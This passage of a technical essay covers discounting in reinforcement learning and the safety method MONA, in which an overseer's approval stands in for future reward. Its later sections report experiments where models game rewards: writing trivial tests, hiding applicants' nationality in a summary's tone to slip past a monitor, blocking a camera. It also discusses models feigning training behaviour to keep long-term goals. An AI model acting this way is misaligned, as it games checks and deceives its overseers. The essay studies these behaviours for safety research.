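Discounting enters this formula twice. The return $G_t$ discounts each reward by its distance from the action, and the outer weight $\gamma^t$ discounts the action by its distance from the start of the episode. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the outer weight is below 0.007 by step 500, so an agent trained with the full formula would learn very little from the later part of a long episode.

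Most programs keep the discount inside $G_t$ and drop the outer weight. Nota and Thomas checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including the widely used PPO, and found that all eight omit it. Only one of the eight accompanying papers pointed this out. Two others wrongly presented the update without this weight as the gradient of the discounted return.

Nota and Thomas proved that the shortened update is not, in general, the gradient of any function, so we can't assume that training climbs some objective, even an unstated one. They revised their paper in October 2026, correcting several statements and narrowing their claims about particular algorithms, but they kept the main result.

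The proof uses a standard fact about functions of two variables. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the slopes of a smooth function in $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, then $F_1$ must change with $\theta_2$ at the same rate as $F_2$ changes with $\theta_1$. If the two rates differ, no smooth function has those slopes.

In their counterexample, the agent first continues with probability $p_1$ or stops and gets nothing. If it continues, it takes a reward of 1 with probability $p_2$ or leaves it, and the episode ends. Each probability has its own parameter, of the same kind as in the key task, so the slope of $p_1$ in $\theta_1$ is $p_1' = p_1(1-p_1)$, and likewise for $p_2$. The average update without the outer weight is

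$$F_1 = \gamma\, p_1'\, p_2, \qquad F_2 = p_1\, p_2'.$$

The reward comes one step after the first choice, so $F_1$ contains a $\gamma$. $F_2$ doesn't, because the reward comes immediately after the second choice and the outer weight that would have supplied a $\gamma$ has been dropped. The derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ is $\gamma p_1' p_2'$, and the derivative of $F_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$ is $p_1' p_2'$. These are equal only if $\gamma = 1$.

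The update moves $\theta_1$ as if the goal were $\gamma p_1 p_2$ and $\theta_2$ as if it were $p_1 p_2$. Restoring the outer weight makes both slopes belong to $\gamma p_1 p_2$. Without that weight, no single function has both slopes, just as no scoring function $u$ could exist for the cyclic preferences over contracts. Adding up the slopes around a small closed loop in the parameters gives a nonzero total, whereas the slopes of a single function would add up to zero.

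In this example, the agent still learns the best policy, which is to continue and take the reward, because both slopes are positive. But the usual guarantee that gradient methods reach a sensible solution no longer holds.

### Training towards the worst policy

Nota and Thomas give another example of how badly this can go. In it, $\gamma = 0$ and a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing action 1 over action 2 in every state. The agent makes two choices that matter, and the second also determines a large final reward.

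| Policy | Reward for first choice | Reward for second choice | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | −2 | 100 | 99 |
| Always action 2 | −1 | 2 | −100 | −99 |

It's hard to justify anything except always choosing action 1. It gives the highest total reward and the highest first reward, and when $\gamma = 0$ the discounted return from the start is just the first reward.

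At the first choice, action 1 earns 2 more than action 2, so the average update there raises the parameter by $2p(1-p)$ times the step size. At the second choice, action 2 earns 4 more immediately, which lowers the parameter by $4p(1-p)$ times the step size. The net change is $-2p(1-p)$ times the step size, which is negative for every $p$. The outer weight would have been zero at every step after the start, removing the second choice's contribution. Without this weight, $p$ falls towards 0, going from 0.5 to 0.1 in about 66 updates with a step size of 0.1. The discounted return approaches −1 and the total approaches −99, the lowest values any policy can get.

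Ordinary short-sightedness is milder than this. In a companion example with $\gamma = 0.5$, the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 that comes two steps later. Discounting makes the later reward worth 0.5, so the agent learns to take the 1. This policy has the lowest undiscounted total but maximizes the discounted return that the designer chose.

A discount factor of 0 is extreme, and in the three-reward example any $\gamma$ above 0.01 would fix the problem. But Nota and Thomas point out that longer tasks can reproduce it at 0.99 or higher. Suppose their example had 100 steps between the two choices and 500 between the second choice and the final reward, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The first choice would still contribute $2p(1-p)$, and the second would contribute $(-4 + 200 \times 0.0066)\,p(1-p)$, or about $-2.7p(1-p)$, so the update would still favour action 2. Yet always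 choosing action 1 has a higher discounted return from the start, about 0.51 compared with −0.51 for always choosing action 2.

The harm in these examples depends on one parameter governing both choices. If each choice had its own parameter, dropping the outer weight would only change how fast the agent learned each choice. Nota and Thomas argue that such sharing is normal, since a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, and an agent that sees only part of its situation has to treat different states alike.

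Their theorem covers the average update in episodic tasks, computed with exact values from the current policy's own behaviour. The 2026 revision states that the theorem doesn't settle the question for algorithms that reuse old data, add a bonus for randomness or rescale the gradient. Methods without the outer weight also work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas leave open why.

### One episode as many short ones

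Part of an answer comes from Nota's 2022 paper, which compares the shortened update with the gradient of the undiscounted total. It rests on an identity. Take the discounted value of every state the agent visits, give the first state a weight of 1 and each later one a weight of $1-\gamma$, and add them up. The reward that follows the action at step $t$ then gets the weight

$$\gamma^t + (1-\gamma)\big(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{t-1}\big) = 1,$$

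so the sum is exactly the undiscounted return. An undiscounted episode is therefore equivalent to a collection of discounted ones, with a new one starting at every step.

The usual update improves behaviour within each of these short episodes but omits the starts term of the derivative, which is the effect of the agent's actions on the states in which later episodes begin. Episodic training omits the same term for the button. In the three-reward example, the full gradient of the total is $198p(1-p)$ and the starts term is $200p(1-p)$, so the update is $-2p(1-p)$.

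Nota shows that the omitted part always contains the factor $1-\gamma$, so it is at most a constant times $1-\gamma$. If the designer raises $\gamma$ towards 1 during training, so that $1-\gamma$ shrinks at least as fast as the step size, the update regains the standard guarantees of gradient ascent on the undiscounted return.

This justifies using a $\gamma$ close to 1 but doesn't identify a safe value. The constant grows with the number of states, the largest possible return and the sensitivity of later states to the parameters, and the proof is not designed to keep it small. The result also assumes a smoothness that standard neural networks rarely have, as Nota concedes.

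### Endings and time limits

An episode can stop for two reasons that look identical in the data. A real ending, such as checkmate or a robot falling, is usually called termination. A cut-off, where the training program reaches its limit of, say, 1,000 steps while the robot is still walking, is usually called truncation. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) examines the difference.

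In a value-based method, the target of the last update depends on whether the episode really ended or was cut off. After a real ending, the target is only the reward, as in the button example. After a cut-off, the agent could have continued from its state $s'$, so the method can bootstrap from $s'$ as it does at any other step. A program that treats the cut-off as an ending leaves out the estimated value of $s'$, and so ignores the rewards that would have followed.

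Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step and could walk forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the true value of its state is 100. If training stops every run after 100 steps and treats the stop as an ending, 1 update in 100 has a target of 1 instead of $1 + 0.99V$, where $V$ is the estimated value. If the robot can't see the clock and always appears to be in the same state, $V$ settles at about 50, the solution to $V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.99\, V$. With a limit of 1,000 steps, it settles at about 91. Treating a cut-off as an ending therefore acts like a second discount factor of $1 - 1/N$ for a limit of $N$ steps.

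Losses disappear in the same way. In the dean example, suppose the dean pays 0.2 at signing and the fee of 1 falls due 50 steps later, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the program cuts the run off 10 steps after the signing and treats the cut-off as an ending, the swap is worth +0.2. If it bootstraps instead, and the state records that the agent owes the fee, the value estimate at the cut-off includes the fee. The swap is then worth $0.2 - 0.99^{50} \approx -0.4$, and training discourages it.

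Bootstrapping can only supply what the agent has already learned about the state at the cut-off. The agent's estimate for "owes a fee in 40 steps" has to come from runs in which it signed early enough to reach the payment. If it always signed in the last 50 steps of a run, it would never reach a payment, and the estimate would keep its initial value.

Bootstrapping at a cut-off also doesn't connect one episode to the next. It estimates the value of the state where the run stopped, and the next run may begin somewhere else, with a new contract and no debt. Even so, the designer can often choose whether to treat a boundary as an ending or a cut-off. In the button example, removing the end-of-episode flag meant no longer treating the boundary as an ending.

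Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping at the cut-off if the time limit is only a convenience of training. If the limit is part of the task, as in a game with a final whistle, they treat the cut-off as a real ending and recommend letting the agent observe the time left, because the same position can have a different value with an hour to play than with a minute to play.

REINFORCE with complete returns has no value estimates, so when an episode is cut off, its return includes only the rewards up to that point. Methods that combine a policy gradient with learned values, such as PPO, can add the estimated value of the final state to the return.

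### Preferences that reverse as time passes

With exponential weights $\gamma^k$, discounting changes how much the agent will give up for a later reward, but the agent's preference between two rewards doesn't reverse as they get closer. For a reward of 5 and a reward of 8 that comes ten steps later, the ratio of weighted values is $8\gamma^{10}/5$, however far away the pair is. At every distance, the agent prefers the 8 if $\gamma = 0.99$ and the 5 if $\gamma = 0.95$.

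Hyperbolic discounting, which economists and psychologists often use to describe human choices, gives a delayed reward the weight $1/(1+ck)$, where $c$ sets how steeply the weight falls. The ratio of the two values then depends on the distance. With $c = 0.1$:

| Steps until the 5 | Exponential, $\gamma = 0.99$: the 5 | The 8 | Hyperbolic: the 5 | The 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.83 | 2.65 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
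| 0 | 5 | 7.24 | 5 | 4 |

The hyperbolic agent prefers the 8 from far away and switches to the 5 about seven steps before the 5 is due. A trader can exploit this switch. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for the 5. With 100 steps to go, it will pay 0.1 to swap this ticket for one for the 8. When the 5 is due, it will pay 0.5 to swap back. It ends up with its original ticket and 0.6 less, though each trade looked good to it at the time. As with the dean's first offer, an agent that foresaw the second trade could refuse the first.

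Other schedules can cause reversals too. Suppose the agent counts only rewards in the next 15 steps. When the 5 is 10 steps away, the 8 is 20 steps away, so the agent ignores the 8 and prefers the 5. When the 5 is 3 steps away, the 8 is 13 steps away, so the agent counts both and prefers the 8. A fixed end to the episode does not cause such reversals, because getting closer to a reward does not change whether it falls inside the episode.

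Bootstrapping depends on this consistency. The Q-learning target assumes that the action that will look best from the next state also looks best from the current state. With hyperbolic weights that can be false, and a single estimate for each state and action is no longer enough. One workaround is to learn values for many discount factors at once and average them, because a hyperbolic curve is a mixture of exponential ones. For example, $1/(1+k)$ is the average of $\gamma^k$ over all $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

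### Gamma in language-model training

Nearly all language-model developers train with $\gamma = 1$, and Yang and colleagues found that they rarely try other values. Responses have a finite length, so the return stays finite without a discount. A loss at the end of a response counts in full against its first token, whether the response has 50 tokens or 5,000. Training can therefore penalize a token for losses up to the end of the episode, but not after it.

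A response ends when the model emits its end marker or reaches a maximum length. Programs usually treat the maximum length as a real ending and score the text produced so far. This is reasonable by Pardo's criterion, since the state contains all of that text and the model could in principle learn how much room is left. ThinkPrune, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, uses the limit to teach the model to reason more briefly. It gives zero reward to any response longer than a cutoff and lowers the cutoff over successive rounds.

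A discount factor below 1 would also favour short answers. With $\gamma = 0.999$ per token, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is discounted to 0.37 at the first token of a 1,000-token response, and to 0.02 at the first token of a 4,000-token response. Recent experiments have used discounting to encourage shorter answers, with mixed results.

The method that Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tested multiplies the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens. A separate reward for correct formatting stays undiscounted. Let $p$ be a policy's probability of success and $L$ the average length of its successful attempts. For $\gamma$ close to 1, its discounted return is approximately

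$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big).$$

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for every $\gamma$ sufficiently close to 1 has the highest achievable accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful attempts.

"Sufficiently close" to 1 can mean very close, though. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time after 500 reasoning tokens and another is right 88% of the time after 300. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the less accurate policy has the higher expected discounted return, 0.65 compared with 0.55. The more accurate policy has the higher return only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.9999.

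In the experiments, responses to the school-level maths problems of the GSM8K test became 22% shorter for one model and 13% shorter for another. Accuracy barely changed, going from 91.06% to 91.07% for the first model and from 80.87% to 81.07% for the second. On the harder MATH test, both models' responses became about 22% shorter, and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points.

The way Ayoub and colleagues chose $\gamma$ helps explain the equal accuracy. For each model and dataset, they tried several values and, among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, kept the one that gave the shortest responses. The results show that tuning can find a discount that doesn't reduce accuracy on these tasks. In a separate test on a smaller model, lower values of $\gamma$ kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy. Discounting the whole response instead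 of just the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

For agents that work over many turns, the discount usually applies per turn. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao et al., 2025) trained a web-research agent with a reward for each turn equal to the final reward multiplied by $\gamma$ once for each remaining turn. The agent averaged 18.04 turns, 5.7% fewer than the 19.13 it averaged when trained without the discount. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks was 49.1%, against 48.3% without the discount. It did better on three benchmarks, worse on two and the same on one, so the accuracy gain is slight at best.

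Discounting did real damage in the experiments of Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*. Their agents carry out tasks across several apps in a simulated environment called AppWorld, such as moving a wake-up alarm and disabling the other alarms. After every turn, the program reruns the checks that decide whether the task is complete and rewards the turn for any increase in the share of checks passed. Ma and colleagues trained models of three sizes with $\gamma = 0.95$ and with $\gamma = 1$, three runs each:

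| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed, $\gamma = 0.95$ | Tasks completed, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

The 3-point gap for the smallest model is about as large as the variation between runs. The 10- and 13-point gaps are harder to attribute to that variation, although the largest model's discounted runs varied by about 7 points.

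Ma and colleagues attribute the damage to a "length tax". An extra turn that changes nothing delays every later reward by one turn, which multiplies the credit earlier turns receive for those rewards by $\gamma$, a 5% reduction at $\gamma = 0.95$. They tested this on groups of successful attempts at the same task. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of the groups, depending on the model. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with $\gamma = 1$, this fell to 5% to 16%.

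The models learned to take fewer turns, and success fell most on hard tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the average number of turns on a hard task fell from 31.2 to 24.1, and the success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. On easy tasks, the success rate fell less, from 95.2% to 88.6%. A hard task may need a search or a check that earns no reward by itself, and the penalty for taking another turn is the same whether the turn is useful or wasted.

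These results don't contradict those of Ayoub and colleagues, who tuned the discount until accuracy held, while Ma and colleagues compared $\gamma = 1$ with a single lower value. At 0.95 per turn, a success after 30 turns is worth only 0.23 at the first turn, so the discount is probably far too strong for length to merely break ties. None of the three experiments included an action with an immediate gain and a larger delayed loss, so the evidence on language models covers only how discounting affects length and accuracy.

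## Training for short horizons on purpose

In the button and AppWorld examples, a short horizon is a defect because the agent learns to ignore something that matters to its designer. Some AI safety researchers want to train agents to have short horizons deliberately. A training rule that can discourage an action because it causes a loss 500 steps later can also encourage a plan that takes 500 steps to succeed. If the reward is slightly wrong, the agent may learn a plan the designer would have forbidden. Myopic training scores each action only on immediate or very short-term reward, so the early steps of such a plan get no credit for its later success.

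*Open Problems with Myopia* treats the agent that always presses the button as desirable. Not pressing it gives up reward now for more later, and an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims after release makes a similar trade.

### What a short horizon removes

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. Sometimes one action is enough, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly. Other hacks take several steps. Suppose a camera checks whether a cleaning robot has left the room tidy, and the robot first turns the camera towards a clean corner. Turning the camera earns no reward itself. Training strengthens the action only because its return includes the later rewards, or because bootstrapping passes them back. With $\gamma = 0$, neither happens, so the robot might still turn the camera by chance, but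 the later rewards would not make it do so more often.

Honest plans also lose credit for later rewards. In the locked-door task, a purely myopic agent never buys the key unless someone approves the purchase when it happens.

Well before the current interest in myopia, researchers had built agents that learn from this kind of feedback and rely on a person to consider the later consequences of their actions. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches the agent and gives feedback on what it does, and the agent picks the action it predicts will get the best feedback. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, treats the feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

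Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, saw a limitation in step-by-step feedback. The user must know roughly how to do the task and has to do the credit assignment. They preferred to have the user judge outcomes and let reinforcement learning work out which actions led to them. They expected agents taught step by step would typically not become much better than people at the task.

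### An objective with approval in place of the future

The most developed version of myopic training for language models is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, compare three quantities that training could maximize when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s_i$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary:}\quad & r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big] \\
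\text{myopic:}\quad & r(s_i, a) \\
\text{MONA:}\quad & r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgements, or another AI system. The estimate must not depend on what happened after the action.

In the key task, an overseer who knows about the locked door might give the purchase an approval of 5. The purchase then scores $-1 + 5 = 4$, the same as its undiscounted return, and the agent gets that score at the shop without having to reach the door. But if the overseer doesn't know about the door, the purchase scores −1, and training discourages it no matter how often the agent later opens the door.

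To implement this with a policy gradient, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the approval to the rewards and apply the usual update. Each action still affects the state in which the next episode begins, but the update contains no starts term, so the agent gets no credit for that effect. The method omits this term on purpose, although the same omission leads the button agent to its worst policy.

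Farquhar and colleagues state the result as a theorem about which quantities an agent could gain by controlling. An ordinary agent can gain by controlling any later state or reward in the episode, while a MONA agent can gain only by controlling the current state, reward and approval. The proof works out which quantities affect each objective, and later rewards affect only the ordinary one.

### Writing one's own tests

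Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, with the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solves small programming problems in two steps. It writes ten tests, then writes code that earns a reward equal to the share of those tests it passes. Another copy of the model grades the tests for validity and correctness but is not told to check whether they cover the problem. The grade counts for a tenth as much as the code reward.

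The multi-step hack is to write correct tests that are trivially easy to pass. Suppose that careful tests and trivial ones both get full marks, but the model's code passes 70% of the careful tests and all of the trivial ones:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Score of the test-writing step, ordinary training | Same step, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
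| Trivial | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests by 0.30, and in the experiment the model learned to write them. After 300 to 400 training steps, its tests were narrower than those of the MONA model. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of every word, all its non-empty test inputs were single words. After about 500 steps, it typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The reward also included a penalty of 0.002 per character of code, so leaving out the call to the sorting function raised the reward by another 0.016.

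The MONA model earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests it had not seen. These results came from ten runs of each method. Farquhar and colleagues departed from normal practice by telling the model in its prompt that it was a "bad programmer", because the original model was already too good at these problems for training to show any improvement. They think the prompt affected exploration in subtle ways.

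The table also shows that MONA gives careful and trivial tests the same score, so it doesn't push the model away from trivial ones. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) raised this with David Lindner, who helped to develop MONA. Lindner replied that the automatic grader probably gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He added that nobody had run the experiment with a grader that rewarded correctness alone.

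The grader only has to score trivial tests slightly lower for MONA to favour careful ones. If it gave the trivial tests 0.95 instead of 1, MONA would favour careful tests by 0.005, while ordinary training would still favour the trivial ones by 0.295. Lindner regards such a grader as a fair model of a human overseer, who may not detect a hack but may find its first step odd. If the first step looked as good as the honest alternative, the outcome would depend on which one the model tends to try.

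### Hidden nationality and a blocked camera

In the second environment, a language model reads an invented loan application and writes a summary of the relevant factors. It then accepts or rejects the loan based only on the summary. A correct decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicts the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average a reward of at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. A monitor penalizes summaries that mention nationality or hint at it.

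The model given ordinary training scored above 0.4, while its monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For one Welsh applicant, whom the data marked for acceptance, the summary described the finances neutrally. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned about an extremely low margin. Changing nationalities sharply reduced the model's reward, which confirms that its decisions depended on them. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing nationalities barely affected its score.

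An accident in one experiment counts against the idea that the monitor taught the model to hide its reasoning. The researchers gave the monitor's reward the wrong sign, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The result is still evidence that rewards for later decisions can shape earlier text in ways a monitor misses.

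The third environment is a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designer wants exactly one box in the hole, but the agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so this hack returns at least 1.5, while the intended behaviour returns less than 1.

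The agent in the main version of this experiment plans by exact calculation, so Farquhar and colleagues could vary how many steps ahead it counted. They based the approval on the values of a policy that behaves as intended. The agent blocked the camera with longer horizons, but not with a horizon of one step, which is MONA. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but even with large noise, some horizons gave good performance without the hack. With no approval at all, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

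A separate test with a neural network started from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the hack in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. MONA therefore does more than keep the policy from discovering the hack, at least when the approval is accurate.

In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion across auctions and MONA to prevent it, but ordinary training never settled on collusion, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents it. The successful comparisons are therefore limited to two-step tasks for one small language model and a grid where the hack is known in advance.

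### Approval that sees the outcome

MONA's safety depends on where the approval comes from. One convenient way to get it is to let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and use the copy's reward as the approval for the first step. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications, and the hack returned. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to decide by nationality without being told to.

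They rank six sources of approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this action | Little hacking, but the agent can't learn plans beyond the overseer's ability |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Hacks that look useful in advance |
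| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders foresee a hack and bet on the high reward without reporting the hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The agent nudges the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Most hacks that ordinary training would find |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and computes the return | Everything that ordinary training would find |

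The main experiments used the second kind. The kinds of approval further down the table contain more information about real outcomes, so they guide the agent better towards high reward, including reward the designer didn't mean to offer.

### Does foresight bring the incentives back?

Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) challenges the idea that approval is safer than reward. In Filan's retelling of its main example, an AI system is writing a book and an overseer scores each paragraph. To score the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the finished book. If that book would contain propaganda for AI, but the overseer expects to like it or expects it to sell, the first paragraph gets a high score. Training has then rewarded the first step in a long manipulative plan, even though it never counted a later reward.

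There is a mathematical reason to take this seriously. Suppose the approval already includes the immediate reward, and write $M(s,a)$ for the total score of action $a$ in state $s$. An ordinary agent has the same best actions if its reward is

$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

with the last term set to 0 at the end of the episode. (If the next state is random, the formula uses its average.) Putting this reward into the Q-learning target gives back $M(s,a)$, so the agent's true value estimates are exactly the overseer's scores.

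In the key task with $\gamma = 1$, a perfect overseer scores the purchase 4, either path 5 if the agent has the key, and the push 5. The formula turns these scores back into the original rewards of $4 - 5 = -1$ for the purchase, $5 - 5 = 0$ for the path and 5 for the push. Training on perfect approval therefore produces the same behaviour as training on perfect reward. Farquhar and colleagues similarly prove that MONA with ideal approval finds the best policy for the original reward. If that reward has a flaw and the approval is based on the best way to exploit it, MONA will learn the hack too.

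The case for MONA therefore rests on the effects of human mistakes. A mistaken reward at one state strengthens every sequence of actions that reaches it, including sequences nobody has thought of, whereas mistaken approval strengthens the actions the overseer wrongly likes. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns money by sending malicious emails. If the designer adds a scanner for malicious code and trains the agent against it, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA wouldn't teach this, even if the overseer had never considered the danger, because compressing the code would look no more useful to the overseer than leaving it uncompressed.

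This answers Ngo's book example only in part. The propaganda plan earns approval because the overseer foresees the book and misjudges it, and the same misjudgement would raise the score of every paragraph leading to it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. The disagreement is partly about how overseers judge actions. If they mainly imagine outcomes and rate them, their errors will affect many steps, much as errors in a reward do. If they also judge whether a step is an honest and intelligible way to do the task, some plans like this one will fail at the first step.

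### The overseer's share of the work

MONA also makes the overseer do the credit assignment that Leike and colleagues wanted to give to the agent. Farquhar and colleagues reply that an overseer can often evaluate a plan without being able to produce it. They also prove that MONA can improve on an expert. If the approval is the value that the expert would achieve from the next state, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert from every state, because it chooses the best first action instead of copying the expert's.

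MONA can still keep an agent from learning good actions that its overseer wouldn't approve. In 2016, in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. In Go this would only weaken the agent's play, since the rules define winning exactly. In the programming environment, agents trained with MONA got lower reward but wrote better code, because the reward was faulty. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They advise developers to rely first on monitoring, and to consider MONA where they can't tolerate even rare disguised failures.

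The method also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming environment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code suppressed this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than those spread over many steps. A designer must therefore choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

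An intermediate version counts rewards in full for the next $M$ steps and uses approval to account for later ones. This is a sliding window, so an agent's preferences can reverse as rewards come closer, as in the earlier example with rewards of 5 and 8. Accurate approval would prevent the reversal, because it would account for the 8 while that reward was outside the window. Without accurate approval, looking further ahead can lower an agent's total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small task in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

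### A myopic rule and a far-sighted agent

The short horizon applies to the training rule, and MONA doesn't require the resulting agent to be short-sighted. For example, a model that writes good tests has to think about the code those tests will check.

The 2023 online essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three meanings of "myopic". A myopic model might not think about the future, might place no value on future results, or might choose without regard to the effects of its choices. The essay applies these meanings to pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Thinking several moves ahead helps the model predict the next move in a chess game, so pretraining doesn't discourage thinking about the future.

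Pretraining also doesn't make the model's computation at each token serve only the next prediction. The training signal for a later token also adjusts the computations the model performed on earlier ones, so the model may prepare for hard predictions in advance. The essay reports informal experiments that blocked this signal in four models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared them with four ordinary ones. Blocking it hurt performance only slightly in the smallest models and more as size increased, though the essay gives no figures. Pretraining is myopic only in the third sense, because the text already exists and the model's predictions can't change it.

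An agent that values only the present can still act as if it cared about the future. In a variant of the button in *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing gives the agent 1 now but takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know the current step, but thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, expects to lose by pressing. The essay also notes that any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal. For example, never pressing the button fits the goal of not pressing it. Knowing that an agent is myopic therefore doesn't settle what it will do.

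Carlsmith worries more about the opposite mismatch, in which episodic training produces an agent with long-term goals. He gives the example of training a model to collect gold coins in mazes. It might learn the goal "get gold coins on the episode" or the goal "get gold coins over all time". If a maze holds three coins and nothing in it affects later mazes, both goals lead the model to collect all three. The returns are the same, so reward doesn't favour the first goal. Carlsmith thinks the second may even be more natural, since goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve a maths problem within five minutes may still care afterwards whether someone solves it.

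Training can remove the longer goal if the two goals lead to different actions. Suppose a model can leave one of three coins in the ground, where it will produce five coins in the next episode. A model with the all-time goal leaves it and collects two coins, while a model that cares only about the current episode collects all three, so the update discourages leaving the coin. Carlsmith recommends creating such trade-offs on purpose. He also notes that long-term goals may reduce reward even without deliberate trade-offs, because the model wastes effort on consequences that training doesn't measure.

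This works best early in training. Once a model understands that it is in training and that updates can change its goals, it may take the third coin to protect its all-time goal. It then acts the same as a model without that goal, so the test no longer distinguishes the two.

Approval may make goals beyond the episode more likely. Carlsmith considers short episodes in which people score behaviour by its expected long-term results, for instance on a company's profits. This directs the model's thinking towards the distant future, and the episode's length doesn't limit how far ahead. The scores are also less informative than real outcomes would be, because an evaluator may foresee the company's success but miss the harm it does to others. Training then can't easily distinguish a goal that includes avoiding the harm from one that doesn't. Overall, Carlsmith thinks that long episodes and short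 episodes with far-sighted scoring both make goals beyond the episode more likely. The concern applies to MONA, although its short optimization horizon still means that such goals get no reward from later steps.

### Trades scored one at a time

Suppose the agent again trades contracts A, C and B for a fee of 1 per swap. MONA scores each swap as the fee plus the overseer's approval, and refusing scores 0. The overseer could be a single evaluator who values A at 4, B at 2 and C at 0, and whose approval of each swap equals the change in value. It could instead be a panel of three whose rankings produce the majority-voting cycle described earlier. The panel votes on each swap and gives an approval of 2 if the majority prefers the new contract.

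| Swap | Single overseer's approval | Score | Panel's approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | −4 | −5 | 2 | 1 |
| C for B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B for A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Whole circle | 0 | −3 | 6 | 3 |

The single overseer's approvals cancel over the full cycle, as the contract values did in the one-episode pump, so the scores add up to −3. At least one swap must therefore score −1 or lower. Training discourages that swap, which breaks the cycle.

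Each panel member has a consistent ranking, but the panel's approvals don't cancel, and training strengthens all three swaps. Ordinary training on the same scores would make this mistake too, since the scores add up to 3. Training can penalize the circle of swaps only if an overseer objects to one of them or the return includes the fees and leaves out the faulty approvals.

The two methods give different results if the dean again pays 0.2 at signing and collects the fee later in the episode. With $\gamma = 1$, ordinary training counts the full loss of 2.4 and discourages the circle. Myopic training without approval scores each swap at 0.2 and encourages it. An overseer can correct this by subtracting the future fee from the approval, but only if they know the fee is coming.

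An overseer with a record of earlier trades might approve the first two swaps and object to the third because the agent originally had A for free. MONA would then make only the third swap less likely, so the agent would stop with contract B after paying 2.

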